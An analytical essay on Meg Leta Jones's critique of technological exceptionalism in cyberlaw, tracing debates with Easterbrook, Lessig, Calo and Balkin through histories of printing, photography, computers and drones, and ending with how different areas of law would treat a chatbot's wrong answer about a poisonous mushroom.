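# "Does Technology Drive Law?": Meg Leta Jones on technological exceptionalism and the case for new AI law

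## The theory that new technology forces new law

*Does Technology Drive Law?* (2017), by Meg Leta Jones, disputes a belief common in cyberlaw, the branch of legal scholarship that deals with the internet and digital technology. The belief, which Jones calls technological exceptionalism, is that some inventions are so new that the law has to change to accommodate them. Jones argues that no invention has ever forced the law to change. She holds a law degree and a doctorate and chairs the Communication, Culture and Technology department at Georgetown University. Her staff profile, Georgetown University's *Meg Jones*, lists books on the right to be forgotten and on the history of browser cookies. The Brussels Privacy Hub issued the article in July 2017 as a working paper, marked as a first draft, and the *University of Illinois Journal of Law, Technology and Policy* published it in 2018. Kaminski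 (2021), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, quotes the thesis from the journal version, where the wording is almost exactly the same as in the draft.

Jones begins with a workshop on policy for autonomous systems, which two US government agencies held in Washington in January 2016. The officials, company representatives, roboticists and researchers there kept returning to whether driverless cars were new, though nobody asked this outright. The industry people pointed out that carmakers already sold cars with cruise control, automatic parking and reverse braking. Others talked about jobs, traffic, city planning, insurance and privacy. Both groups seemed to accept that regulators could mostly leave driverless cars alone if they were not new, but needed a new legal and ethical approach if they were. The dispute about what the law should do had therefore become a dispute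 about how new the cars were, and a manufacturer who wanted no new rules had good reason to present them as an extension of cruise control. Novelty can also be used to argue against regulation. Jones notes that policymakers also hear of technologies so innovative that nobody could understand them well enough to regulate them in advance.

### From horses to robots

Lawyers were already arguing about whether digital technology needs its own law at the first cyberlaw conferences. In 1996 the organisers of a symposium at the University of Chicago asked Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, to speak on property in cyberspace. Easterbrook (1996), in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, replied that one might as well teach a course on the law of the horse. Horse cases can concern sales, kicks, racing licences or veterinary care. A student who read every case about kicks would still not understand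 torts, the law of civil wrongs, and would do better to learn the general rules and then apply them to horses. He advised developing a sound law of intellectual property before applying it to computer networks. Judges had not yet worked out how copyright applied to photocopying, and the Supreme Court had split 4 to 4 on the question. Networks made copying even cheaper, but he thought this was a reason to hire more prosecutors rather than change the substance of the law.

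Despite the slogan, Easterbrook supported some new rules. He wanted property rights in internet domain names, where none existed, and standard protocols that would let computers negotiate permission and payment for copies. He also remarked in passing that Gutenberg's movable type created the political demand for copyright, the kind of causal claim that Jones later disputes.

The best-known reply came from Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who had been in the audience. In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) argued that the internet does teach something general about law, because it shows how many things besides law regulate behaviour. He named four constraints: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the built or natural world as people find it. On the internet, the architecture is code, meaning the software and hardware. A ban on selling pornography to minors mostly works in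 shops, where children can hardly hide their age, but it failed online because websites had no easy way to tell a child from an adult. Lawmakers could respond by changing the law or by pushing programmers to change the code.

Jones counts Lessig "to some degree" among the exceptionalists. The qualification is needed because Lessig's view is hard to reconcile with the idea that the internet's fixed features dictate its law. He wrote that "Cyberspace has no nature", meaning that programmers could have designed it differently and that governments could press them to redesign it. David Post, whom Jones also names, fits the description better. In 1996 he and David Johnson argued that laws tied to territory had no place online.

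Easterbrook's lecture failed as a forecast about scholarship. "He was wrong," writes Kaminski, who points to a field that is alive and thriving. The field's success shows that scholars found enough common questions to study together, but not that the internet required a systematic change in the law. Jones suspects that the need to defend the young field made its members attached to novelty, because they had to insist that the internet was different to justify their work. They neglected older work such as Laurence Tribe's 1970s writing on technology assessment, which did not take technologies one at a time.

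Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, then applied the argument to robots, and Jones mainly attacks his version. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) starts from what he calls a technology's essential qualities, those that distinguish it from earlier technologies and from its own components. The internet's are connection (people can reach one another cheaply at any distance), collaboration (they can share and alter the same digital objects) and control (whoever runs the software can watch and constrain them). Each quality created problems for lawyers. Because of connection, for example, a federal court had to decide whether people in Pennsylvania could sue a Californian company in their own state simply because they could open its website.

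Calo argues that robots have a different set of qualities. Embodiment means that software can now do physical harm. Emergence means that a robot may carry out a task in a way nobody could have anticipated. Social valence is the human tendency to treat robots as social actors, and he cites a soldier in Iraq who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue one. Calo expects these qualities to prompt their own legal debate, and thinks the law may need a category halfway between person and object.

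Calo calls a technology exceptional when its arrival in the mainstream "requires a systematic change to the law or legal institutions" to preserve an existing balance of values or, if necessary, replace it. A few new statutes are not enough, since dozens of American states already had laws on robots when he wrote, but the legal order does not have to break down either. His candidates are the railroad, which arguably sped the spread of negligence as the test of liability for accidents; the smallpox vaccine, which helped launch a central part of the modern administrative state; and radio, for which the United States created a separate commission in the 1920s.

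Jones reduces Calo's definition of technological exceptionalism to two elements, a dramatic technological change and the systematic legal change it necessitates. She grants that the term has no set definition and asks readers to keep their own usage apart from hers. Her version omits an important condition, which is that Calo thinks the law must change if people want to keep a certain balance of values. Two countries that started from different balances could respond differently to the same technology without contradicting him. He also describes the railroad, vaccine and radio reforms as changes that people "perceived as necessary", which is weaker than saying that nothing else was possible. The theory Jones sets out to refute is therefore somewhat stronger than the one Calo stated, although her reading is understandable because he writes of qualities that "drive" legal debate.

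Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, made the first published objection to essential qualities. In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Balkin (2015) observed that people keep finding new uses for their tools, so any list of a technology's essential features reflects only how people use it at the time. Thirty years earlier, someone might have said that the essence of a cell phone was making calls away from home. In 1991, before the web spread, the internet's essence might have seemed to be anonymity and cheap transmission across borders. By 1999 people worried about filtering and surveillance instead, and a few years later they were excited about open-source projects and crowdsourcing. Calo's three qualities look stable only because he drew them up after two decades of such changes.

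Balkin also argues, in a point closer to Jones's own view, that lawyers see physical harm as the important fact about robots partly because of earlier legal decisions. American judges had limited liability for purely economic losses from digital technology, and Congress had given online services immunity from many claims. Once software could physically injure people, it fell outside those protections. Balkin would rather ask what a technology makes newly salient in social life. Jones presents her article as a continuation of his reply, with evidence from the history and sociology of technology.

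### Determinism and the pacing problem

Scholars in those fields use "technological determinism" as an unflattering name for explanations in which inventions transform societies. Determinists hold that technology develops independently of social, economic and political forces, and that it causes social change. The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, described the naive form as the idea that technology develops "as the sole result of an internal dynamic". People outside universities commonly talk about technology this way. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* finds the habit in virtually every influential American who speaks about AI, including Bernie Sanders, who describes AI as an independent force acting on the public.

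Jones finds both claims of technological determinism in exceptionalism. The causal claim, that technology changes how people live and so the law has to change, is easy to see. The claim that technology develops independently of society is harder to see. Exceptionalists start from a technology's declared function, what the machine can do, and ask how the law should respond. They don't ask who decided what the machine was for, or why lawmakers accepted that description.

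This charge is only half fair to Calo. He does explain where inventions come from, tracing the internet to military money for a network that could survive damage, and robotics to investment by armed forces and search companies. But he treats a technology's qualities as more or less settled once it is in wide use, and Balkin's example of the cell phone is evidence against that.

Exceptionalism also gives legal scholars a method, which Jones breaks into five steps. The scholar assesses a technological advance, describes the social problems it brings, applies existing law to them, lists where that law falls short, and recommends changes. For driverless cars, a scholar might describe the sensors and software, point to crashes with no driver to blame, apply ordinary negligence law, find gaps in it, and draft a statute.

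Anyone who works in this order considers law only at the third step, after the technology exists and the trouble has begun. This leads easily to the pacing problem, the claim that law cannot keep up with technology. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) makes the stronger claim that innovation is outrunning laws and regulations by a growing margin, and that governments must rethink how they regulate many sectors. Jones argues that choosing this approach entrenches the problem, and that scholars who spend their careers proposing legal remedies for each new device accept a degree of irrelevance they could avoid.

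Jones is right that a method which starts from the finished machine will always find that the law lags behind it. The lag could still be real, since regulators might also be slow. Bennett Moses (2007) takes a milder view in *Recurring Dilemmas*, calling technological change "often the occasion for legal problems" while noting that not every technology produces lawsuits or scholarship. One can hold that view without being a determinist. Jones still calls the five steps a worthy line of research even if exceptionalism is wrong, partly because they leave room for finding a real effect of technology where there is one.

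### What Jones borrows from studies of technology

Her alternative comes from science and technology studies, a field that examines how science, machines and societies shape one another. Its most direct answer to determinism is the social construction of technology, or SCOT. In *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker proposed that researchers treat machines, like scientific facts, as social constructs. The standard example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists manufacturers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who disliked cyclists among those who had a view of it.

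Jones sets out the theory in four components. Interpretive flexibility means that people can understand, use and design the same thing in different ways, so a bicycle can be a sporting challenge to one person and a hazard to another. Relevant social groups are sets of people who share one such meaning. Stabilization and closure occur when these groups stop fighting over the design. The wider social context supplies the norms and politics that influence everyone's interpretation. Klein and Kleinman (2002) explain in *The Social Construction of Technology* that designers stop changing a thing because the relevant groups accept that it works for them, not because it objectively works. Sometimes declaring that no problem remains is enough to bring about closure.

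Jones gives space to Winner, a serious critic of constructivism. Winner's *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993) faults the constructivists for explaining why one device prevails but neglecting its effects on people. He argues that they study the groups that influenced the design and overlook those that had no say in it. Their focus on the immediate interests of the groups they study also hides larger cultural and economic forces, and they decline to judge whether another version of a technology would have been better. The complaints about consequences and judgement should matter most to lawyers, because courts and legislatures have to deal with harm and decide what ought to happen.

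Winner's most famous example of politics in design is the low bridges on the way to Long Island, which supposedly kept out buses and the people who relied on them. Jones and Lessig both retell the story. Joerges reports in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* that it is contrary to fact. Designs may well favour some people over others, but the bridges are poor evidence for it.

Jones takes a position between Winner and the constructivists, drawing on the idea of co-production from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies. Co-production means that technology and social order shape each other. An object has affordances, the behaviours that its design makes possible, and these are real and not neutral. A camera lets people take pictures of strangers, whatever anyone thinks of it. But how people interpret that ability depends on their society, so on this view affordances alone cannot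 explain a social upheaval or a new body of law.

Jones contrasts two views of what a technology is. Lawrence Friedman, a scholar of law and society, wrote in 2004 that "An automobile is an automobile is an automobile", in Tokyo as in Buenos Aires, and that there is no Brazilian style of computer. Norman Balabanian had argued in 1993 that a technology is more than its machines. His definition of computers includes the networks that link them, the data banks, the know-how to use them and the power that comes with controlling them. Jones builds on this to count physical objects, know-how, personnel, organisation, and political and economic power as parts of any technology. If Friedman is right, a driverless car is the same thing everywhere and should strain the law in much the same way everywhere. On Balabanian's definition, a driverless car in Germany, with German insurers, engineers and regulators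 around it, is a different technology from one in Arizona.

Jones's argument may rely too heavily on her wide definition of technology. If a technology includes institutions and power by definition, it can hardly act on society from outside, and exceptionalism fails before any historical evidence is considered. Jones says as much when she writes that it could never happen, because technology is so much more than function. A defender of Calo could accept the definition and restate exceptionalism as a claim about the physical object alone, that its capabilities left lawmakers no real choice. Testing that claim would require historical evidence.

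Jones adapted her title from *Does Technology Drive History? The Dilemma of Technological Determinism*, a 1994 collection edited by the historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, changing one word in the question and one in the subtitle. She reports that the answer to the historians' question is no, "though complicated and evolving", and in her view technology does not drive legal change either. The analogy between history and law is reasonable as far as exceptionalists say that technology changes law by first changing society, but Jones does not rely on it. She wants scholars to study the legal construction of technology, meaning how legal cultures come to treat a device as new or familiar, but first she tests what exceptionalism predicts. If a technology's qualities force legal change, the same sequence of invention, strain and reform should appear in every country the technology reaches.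 She looks for that sequence in the histories of the printing press, the internet, the camera, the computer and the drone.

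## Five technologies as a test of the theory

Exceptionalism passes Jones's test if lawyers in each country tried applying existing law to the new technology and found the law inadequate before lawmakers changed it. She picked information and communication technologies that people often call exceptional, and began with the two that should fit the theory best, the printing press and the internet.

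### Printing and the internet

Movable type transformed Europe but made little difference in China or Korea, so the technology alone does not explain its effects. Bi Sheng invented it in China about four hundred years before Gutenberg, and by 1234 Korea had taken the lead in using it. With so many characters to cast and sort, though, writing by hand or carving a whole page into a woodblock was still easier, and woodblocks dominated Chinese printing until the nineteenth century. Europe had a short alphabet, a good supply of paper, and religious and political quarrels that gave people material to print.

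Jones adds that centuries passed between the arrival of the printing press and the first copyright laws, which grew out of ideas about authorship and ownership. England's statute of 1710 is usually considered the earliest. But she concedes in a footnote that some legal protection came much sooner. Once printing had become a business, authorities granted "privileges", exclusive rights to print a book within a certain territory. The history of French privileges that she cites begins in 1498, roughly fifty years after Gutenberg's press. Jones separates these grants from copyright because they did not protect the intangible work. The distinction is sound, but exceptionalism predicts only that new law will follow a new capability, and the privileges were new law. The printing press also influenced the American constitution. According to *Freedom of the Press 20* (2016), the framers of the Bill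 of Rights understood "the press" to mean mainly the printing press, rather than journalists.

For the internet, Jones focuses on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an American rule that largely frees online platforms from liability for what their users post. Publishing something online may therefore carry no liability even when publishing the same words on paper would. The law professor Eric Goldman has called Section 230 a flagship example of the belief that the internet needed different rules. Jones points out that only the United States has this rule. Other countries regulate the same medium differently, holding a platform liable once its operator knows about unlawful content.

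The internet also did not dissolve national borders, although Johnson and Post had expected it to. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued in 2006 that states still controlled what happened online within their territory, and courts have since strengthened that control. Kaminski points to the European Union's highest court, which issued its "right to be forgotten" ruling in 2014 and has twice struck down agreements under which companies sent Europeans' personal data to the United States. The second of those decisions came in 2020, after Jones had published.

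The survival of borders is good evidence against Post. The comparison over platform liability is less decisive. Countries set different rules for when a company is liable for what its users say, but the internet had forced all of them to address the question.

### The camera and the right to privacy

Jones discusses the camera in the most detail because American privacy lawyers tell a story about it that closely fits exceptionalism. In this story, George Eastman made cameras available to amateurs, who photographed people without their consent, and in 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis responded with the article "The Right to Privacy". American law later turned their idea into four torts.

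Her first objection, based on dates and prices, is that Warren and Brandeis were anticipating a technology, so law was not following one. The camera they knew was Eastman's Kodak of 1888, which cost $25 and came with enough film for a hundred pictures. The owner then posted the whole camera back to the company, which charged $10 to develop the film. A pocket model followed in 1895 at $5. The camera meant for everyone was the Brownie, a $1 cardboard box that Kodak advertised to children, and it came out in 1900, ten years after their article. Jones's draft is inconsistent about this date. One passage describes the Brownie as heavy and expensive in 1890 and puts its democratic phase twenty years later, while another gives its debut as 1900. Waite, in *The drone age is here, and we're screwing it up*, also places it in 1900.

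Her own account of the Kodak makes this hard to accept. Despite the price, amateurs took it up so eagerly that their pictures appeared in advertisements and in bulk stacks in dime stores. Warren and Brandeis complained about "instantaneous photography" two years after the Kodak went on sale, which looks more like a reaction than a forecast. Their article was also not law. New York's legislature created a limited right to privacy in 1903, and Georgia's supreme court recognised a broader one in 1905, both after the Brownie. However, they were responding to companies that had put people's portraits in advertisements, not to amateurs with snapshots.

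Jones is more persuasive about the other causes. Warren and Brandeis also complained about newspapers and celebrity gossip. The historian Samantha Barbas connects the right to privacy with a sensational press and with city life, in which people increasingly judged strangers by their appearance. Many middle-class Americans also believed that an unguarded expression revealed a person's deepest feelings, which made a candid photograph more troubling than it might have been elsewhere. The camera was also not the most alarming device of the period. In 1896 the trade journal *The Electrical Age* reported one writer's fear that an "X-ray Kodak fiend" would soon spy on families through brick walls.

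The comparison with France and Britain is the best evidence in the article. In 1867 Alexandre Dumas, who wrote *The Three Musketeers*, went to court over photographs of himself with his mistress, Adah Isaac Menken, that the photographer had circulated. Dumas admitted that he had sold the rights, but the Paris court held that someone who has agreed to such exposure must be able to withdraw consent to protect their dignity. The court drew on ideas about private life from the debate over a press law of 1819, two decades before photography reached the public. French law thus protected people against the publication of photographs twenty-one years before the Kodak, and in the 1950s and 1960s French judges widened that protection into a general right to privacy.

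British lawyers relied instead on the law of confidence. A claim depended on an existing relationship between the two parties, such as a promise to keep a secret, and not on how the information had been captured. This left little room for a complaint against a stranger with a camera. Judges moved away from this approach only after the Human Rights Act of 1998, passed to bring British law into line with the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2004 the Law Lords ruled on the model Naomi Campbell's claim against a newspaper over photographs of her leaving a Narcotics Anonymous meeting. They still declined to recognise a free-standing right to privacy, but they extended the law of confidence to cover her case, and one of them suggested that "misuse of private information" would be a better name for the wrong. The British part of the comparison is the least finished, and the draft still contains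 a bracketed reminder to research more cases involving photographs.

France had one form of a right to privacy before the snap camera, and Britain went without one for a century after it, so the snap camera did not make such a right necessary. But photography still helps explain how the right developed. Dumas and Campbell both sued over photographs, and Jones accepts that the camera, though not the snap camera in particular, played an important role in France.

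### Computers and drones

European legislatures treated computers as a legal novelty earlier than Congress did. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970 that applied only to automated processing. Sweden's act of 1973 covered records in machine-readable form and required permission from a Data Inspection Board to put records into that form. West Germany's federal act of 1977 prohibited the processing of personal data unless a law or the person's consent allowed it. In 1978 France gave people a right not to have decisions with legal effects made about them by automated processing alone.

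The American statutes were narrower. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 does not mention computers, although legislators discussed them while preparing it. In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare proposed five principles, including a ban on secret record systems and a right to correct one's own file. Its members discussed computers at length, then recommended the same safeguards for paper records, partly because automated and manual systems were hard to distinguish. They wanted a broad law, but Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974, which binds only federal agencies.

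Jones attributes the difference to politics and history. Europeans had recent experience of what states could do with information about people. American officials tended to see computers as a remedy for bias, corruption and waste. American businesses had also used tabulating machines since the start of the century, so there was no obvious point at which the computer was new.

This explains why the laws differed, but legislators on both sides of the Atlantic took up computerised records within the same few years. The obvious explanation for the timing is that they were responding to the same technology. They also agreed on a good deal. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, with strong American influence, issued guidelines that included rights to see and correct one's data. The West German debate even followed the sequence Jones was looking for, since supporters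 of the federal act first had to overcome the argument that existing law was enough.

Jones would probably ask which technology that was. Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), an influential warning about new threats to privacy, discussed computers alongside hidden microphones, television cameras the size of a cigarette packet, a "radio pill" that transmitted from inside the body, polygraphs and personality tests. Westin was writing during the civil rights era, when Congress was already passing laws on new ideas about personhood. Almost anything looks new when described in enough detail and familiar when described in general enough terms, and exceptionalists have no rule for choosing the level of detail. This is a weakness in the theory, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because Jones had to choose a level of detail for each of her own cases.

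Americans treated drones as a new technology, while Britain and Germany fit them into existing rules. The Federal Aviation Administration barred commercial drones until it had written rules for them, and Jones counts three states that imposed moratoriums. A spokesperson for the Washington Nationals baseball team, asked whether it had permission for its promotional drone, answered that the team did not get its pop flies cleared either, and those went higher. Britain's data protection regulator added drones to its code of practice for surveillance cameras. German lawyers applied the rule for ordinary photographs, which forbids publishing someone's picture without consent. Jones describes this as data protection, but the provision she quotes is an image right in a 1907 statute.

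The comparison partly mixes two subjects, because the aviation agency's ban concerned flying, while the British and German examples concern privacy. Jones mentions that European countries also restrict the size of drones and where they may fly, and require licences and insurance, so regulators on both continents wrote rules for drones as aircraft. The contrast holds for privacy, because European countries already had general laws on personal data and long experience of regulating cameras, and the United States did not. This is why Jones calls drones "arguably much newer in the U.S. than elsewhere."

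### What the variation proves

The five histories refute the claim that a technology's features dictate one legal outcome. Legal systems responded to the same camera and the same computer by creating different rights at different times, and some created hardly any. Earlier lawmakers had many choices, and anyone who says that a new machine leaves lawmakers none has to explain why.

They do not refute the weaker claim that technology is one cause of legal change among several, because causes often have different effects in different surroundings. Jones seems to accept this claim when she writes that technology "is only part of the story", and Kaminski has developed the idea further. She agrees with Jones that technology does not drive the law, but thinks that changes in how people use it open legal rules to challenge, as other social changes do. She borrows from Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel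 the idea that every legal principle comes with an imagined scene, a typical situation that makes sense of it. American free speech law, for example, developed around broadcasting, with one speaker and many passive listeners. Online platforms, where everybody can speak, made that assumption visible, and people could then argue about whether the old principles still applied. Lawmakers may settle the argument in several ways, but it might not have arisen without the technology.

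Calo's position is also harder to refute than the version Jones tests, because it allows countries to start from different balances of values. A country whose law already fits a new device may need no change, which describes German privacy law and drones rather well. Calo tied his 2015 predictions about robots to American compromises in particular. These compromises limited liability for software and websites, and he expected them to break down once software could injure people. A country that had never granted such protection would have less to undo, so his theory should predict variation between countries.

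If this defence lets any absence of reform count as proof that the old law already fitted, no history could contradict the theory. A fairer test would compare countries that started with nearly the same rules. Canada and the United States did, but they reached opposite decisions about patents on the OncoMouse, a genetically engineered mouse. Jones mentions the OncoMouse, but it is not one of her five technologies.

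Jones's choice of cases also matters, because she examines none of Calo's own historical candidates: the railroad, the smallpox vaccine and radio. Calo also distinguished systematic change from superficial change. If a fast-food chain replaced so many workers that most states had to re-examine their tax laws, he would still call the change superficial. Jones needs a similar distinction to decide whether printing privileges or the Privacy Act count as evidence for the theory, but she does not make one.

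Five cases also cannot show that exceptionalism could never happen, and Jones acknowledges that its absence so far would not prove this. Her conclusion that it could never happen depends on her wide definition of technology, and would still depend on it if all five histories had turned out differently.

In a law journal article on proposals to "future proof" the law, Dickinson sees more regularity in the same history. Breakthroughs from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, Dickinson argues, provoke "wonder, then fear, then legislation." But Dickinson considers much of that legislation harmful because it protects established companies and suppresses experiments. The pattern, if it exists, would show that the public often reacts to new technology in the same way, which doesn't mean that the technology requires new law. It could therefore support Jones as easily as Calo.

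### Calo's position in 2025

Calo has since moved much closer to Jones. In October 2025, Hendrix interviewed him about his book *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach* for *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* (Hendrix, 2025). Calo said that technology is a social fact like any other, which shapes society and is shaped by it. He accepted exceptionalism about technology only with regard to "the perception of its difference and not its actual difference". He said that people treat technology, unlike other social facts, as inevitable and as impossible or unwise to regulate.

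Calo gave an example from a US Senate hearing on police drones at which he testified. The industry placed on the table a small quadcopter that could fly for only fifteen minutes, and everyone took it as their point of reference. He thought the senators and their constituents were really worried about aerial surveillance in general, which did not depend on that model.

The change had begun before the book. In a 2023 review for Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend scholarship, Woodrow Hartzog describes an earlier article in which Calo faulted his own field for technological determinism and for overlooking science and technology studies. Daniel Gervais, in a 2026 review also for Jotwell, quotes the book's description of technology as "a contingent bundle of affordances, rather than a stable construct". Lavrenteva (2025), in *Book Review*, explains that Calo treats the pacing problem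 as an analytical difficulty, not a reason for regulators to do nothing. Neither Hendrix nor these reviewers mention a reply by Calo to Jones, although she had made several of the same points eight years earlier.

Calo's method has four steps. A scholar first defines the technology, then works out how it changes what people can do and whom this affects. The third step is legal analysis, where the scholar must state a normative baseline, meaning the values by which to judge the result, and the fourth is choosing an intervention. Wu (2026), in *Book review*, lists three possible baselines: restoring the situation before the technology disrupted it, advancing an existing goal such as efficiency, or arguing for a new status quo. Calo built the balance of values into his definition of exceptionalism in 2015, but he now asks each scholar to say openly which balance they want and why.

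Calo's method still looks for novelty. In Hendrix's summary, the first step pays particular attention to what is "non-contingent and novel" about a technology, and Wu reports that Calo asks which attributes are essential to it and which distinguish it from other technologies. Calo means this partly as a precaution, since someone who separates what is essential to augmented reality from what is contingent is less likely to write a law around one company's headset. Balkin's objection still applies, however, because people may find uses that change what seems essential. Calo also defines technology more narrowly than Jones does, as artefacts and systems that people make to alter human affordances, so he can still ask what the object itself contributes.

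The order of his method also resembles the five steps Jones criticised, starting with the technology and reaching the law near the end. He says the method stays close to what scholars in the field already do. Wu suggests trying the reverse, for instance by collecting the laws that mention autonomous vehicles and working back from them to what lawmakers thought an autonomous vehicle was.

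## How law decides what a technology is

Jones had already recommended something close to the reversal Wu proposes. In her approach, the legal construction of technology, a scholar starts with a legal community, including its judges, officials, doctrines and habits, and asks how its members make sense of a device. One of her models is an article Calo wrote only a year after setting out the essential qualities of robotics. In it he studied how judges had used the word "robot" over five decades, rather than robots themselves.

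Jones only points towards this approach. She writes that the "sole goal" of her article is to disconfirm technological exceptionalism, and she declines to offer a replacement theory, so she gives no formal test that a court could use to decide whether something is new. Seven years later, *Constructing AI Speech* (Kaminski and Jones, 2024) set out the approach more fully and divided it into three parts: the law's objects, its values and its institutions.

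The objects are the things a body of law governs, such as vehicles, publishers or medical devices. A new device has few legal consequences until somebody assigns it to one of these categories, which may not match how people ordinarily describe it. Kaminski cites a Michigan lawsuit over dust from a mine. Trespass required a tangible intrusion, and the court held that dust is generally intangible, while admitting that people can touch it.

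Values, the purposes the law serves, influence how people apply the categories. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined the rule "No vehicles in the park", and Kaminski asks whether it would cover a drone. Someone who thinks the rule exists to keep the park quiet would probably say yes, while someone who thinks it protects the lawns would say no.

Who answers such questions, and with what information, depends on the institution. A court usually waits for two parties to bring it a dispute, whereas an agency can hold workshops and write rules in advance. Jones also allows that ordinary motives may play a part, such as an agency's wish to protect its budget by looking friendly to innovation, or a powerful official's love of driving.

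Whether a technology counts as new depends on all three. Officials have little reason to call it new if they can fit it into an existing category and the result suits the law's purpose. They have more reason if no category fits, or if they dislike the result of using the obvious one. One office can therefore treat a technology as new while another treats it as familiar. A few years after the federal advisory committee had treated computers and paper files alike, members of a national commission on copyright agreed that software belonged in a category of its own, though they argued about what it was.

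### Phones, antennas and a mouse

On 25 June 2014 the US Supreme Court treated one technology as new and another as old. In *Riley v. California* the justices had to decide whether police needed a warrant to search the phone of someone they had arrested. Earlier rulings let officers look inside objects from a suspect's pockets, such as a cigarette packet, without one. The justices refused to extend those rulings to phones, which people carry almost constantly and which hold a record of much of their private lives.

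*ABC v. Aereo* concerned a company that let each subscriber use a tiny remote antenna to watch broadcast television online. Aereo said it merely supplied equipment. The majority ruled for the broadcasters because it thought Aereo closely resembled a cable company, a kind of business that Congress had brought under copyright law in 1976.

The justices could have described either device differently, since a phone is also a container and Aereo's customers did choose what to watch. But *Riley* supports Calo's position more than Jones acknowledges, because the justices relied heavily on how much information a phone can store, which is a fact about the device.

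The OncoMouse comes closer to a controlled comparison. Harvard researchers engineered the mouse to develop cancer, and the university sought patents in the United States and Canada, whose statutes describe what an inventor can patent in almost identical words. In 1980 the US Supreme Court had allowed a patent on an engineered bacterium, finding no relevant difference between living and non-living inventions. The biotechnology company Genentech had filed an influential brief in that case, which presented the science as a small step with large benefits. The American patent office granted the mouse patent in 1988. Public protest led to a five-year pause, but inventors have filed hundreds of applications for animal patents since 1993. Canada's Supreme Court refused the patent in 2002, holding that a higher animal was not a "composition of matter" under the statute.

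Jones concludes that genetic modification seemed far more novel to Canadians than to Americans. In both countries, the mouse met patent law's requirement that an invention be new, but they disagreed about whether it was a new kind of thing that legislators had not meant to include. The Canadian judges split five to four, so one changed vote would have erased the difference between the countries. Jones's appeal to national culture may therefore explain less than it seems to, but the comparison is still good evidence against exceptionalism.

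Jones uses such cases to argue that law can also get ahead of technology, the reverse of the pacing problem. In *Riley* the justices described the phone by what it reveals about its owner, so their reasoning should also cover later devices that hold the same kind of information. Aereo is an even better example because copyright law shaped the system's design, though Jones does not mention this. The company gave every subscriber a separate antenna because an appeals court had ruled in 2008 that a recording system which made a separate copy for each customer did not infringe copyright.

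Lawyers can also go wrong by treating a technology as familiar. In the mid-2010s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, and the European Union's data protection advisers saw connected household devices as a moderate extension of the internet. FTC staff suggested that makers of devices without screens could inform users through QR codes or video tutorials, which a guest in a house with a smart speaker would not see. Jones calls the regulators' approach a missed opportunity, because the important changes were the loss of the screen and the collection of data about people with no direct relationship to the device. Her complaint is convincing, but she makes it much as Calo would, by picking out a feature of the machines and arguing that regulators should have responded to it.

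### One chatbot answer in four areas of law

Kaminski and Jones apply the approach to AI systems that produce text and examine four areas of American and European law. Suppose a chatbot tells a forager that a death cap, a highly poisonous mushroom, is safe to eat, and the forager eats it. Lawyers in each area would view that answer differently.

First Amendment law limits the American government's power to restrict speech. Its goals include democratic self-government and the free exchange of ideas, and courts develop most of it. A judge would first have to decide whether the chatbot's answer is anybody's speech, since the chatbot did not mean to tell the forager anything and its developer never saw the answer. Books do not raise this difficulty. In *Winter*, a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to readers who fell ill after relying on its mushroom guide. In a 2024 review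 for Jotwell, Kaminski discusses the law professor Jane Bambauer's view that a developer should also escape liability if the chatbot resembles a book. If it is more like a doctor, the developer might owe the user greater care.

Content moderation law governs communications platforms and networks, and is meant to balance the harm they do against free speech and innovation. The main question here is who supplied the false sentence, regardless of what the machine intended. If the forager posts the answer on a forum, Section 230 protects the forum as it would for any other post. The developer's position is less clear, because the protection doesn't cover anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* argues that language models generally qualify for it, since they transform what users type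 and draw on material from elsewhere. An opponent could reply that nobody else wrote this particular sentence.

Risk regulation governs complex systems that can do damage, and aims to reduce physical harm and harm to people's dignity. A regulator would be less interested in the chatbot's single answer than in how often it misidentifies poisonous mushrooms, whether the developer tested for this, and whether the developer could have made it refuse to identify wild food. The regulator can ask these questions before anyone eats a mushroom, and without considering the chatbot's intentions.

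Consumer protection law governs dealings between businesses and their customers, and aims to keep markets fair and efficient. Under this law, the regulator would compare the answer with what the company had led people to expect. American law on deceptive practices does not require intent to deceive, so a company that advertised reliable answers could break it by honest mistake. In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that applies this law to the accuracy of AI systems. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, companies could reduce their liability through disclosures if these were prominent enough to change what customers expect.

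Kaminski and Jones conclude that the machine's lack of human intent is a problem only in First Amendment law. Kaminski (2017), in *Authorship, Disrupted*, had already argued more generally that a feature of a technology disrupts the law only where the law's structure makes that feature relevant. Whether chatbots "disrupt the law" therefore depends on the area of law.

The four areas overlap. Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?* explains that a court imposing liability is government action, so the First Amendment applies if the case involves speech. A company facing a consumer protection claim can therefore raise the question of who is speaking again. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, and other organisations have already objected to the FTC's proposal on First Amendment grounds. They urged the agency to withdraw it, arguing that it would make the government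 the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough and that the disclaimers would make the constitutional problem worse.

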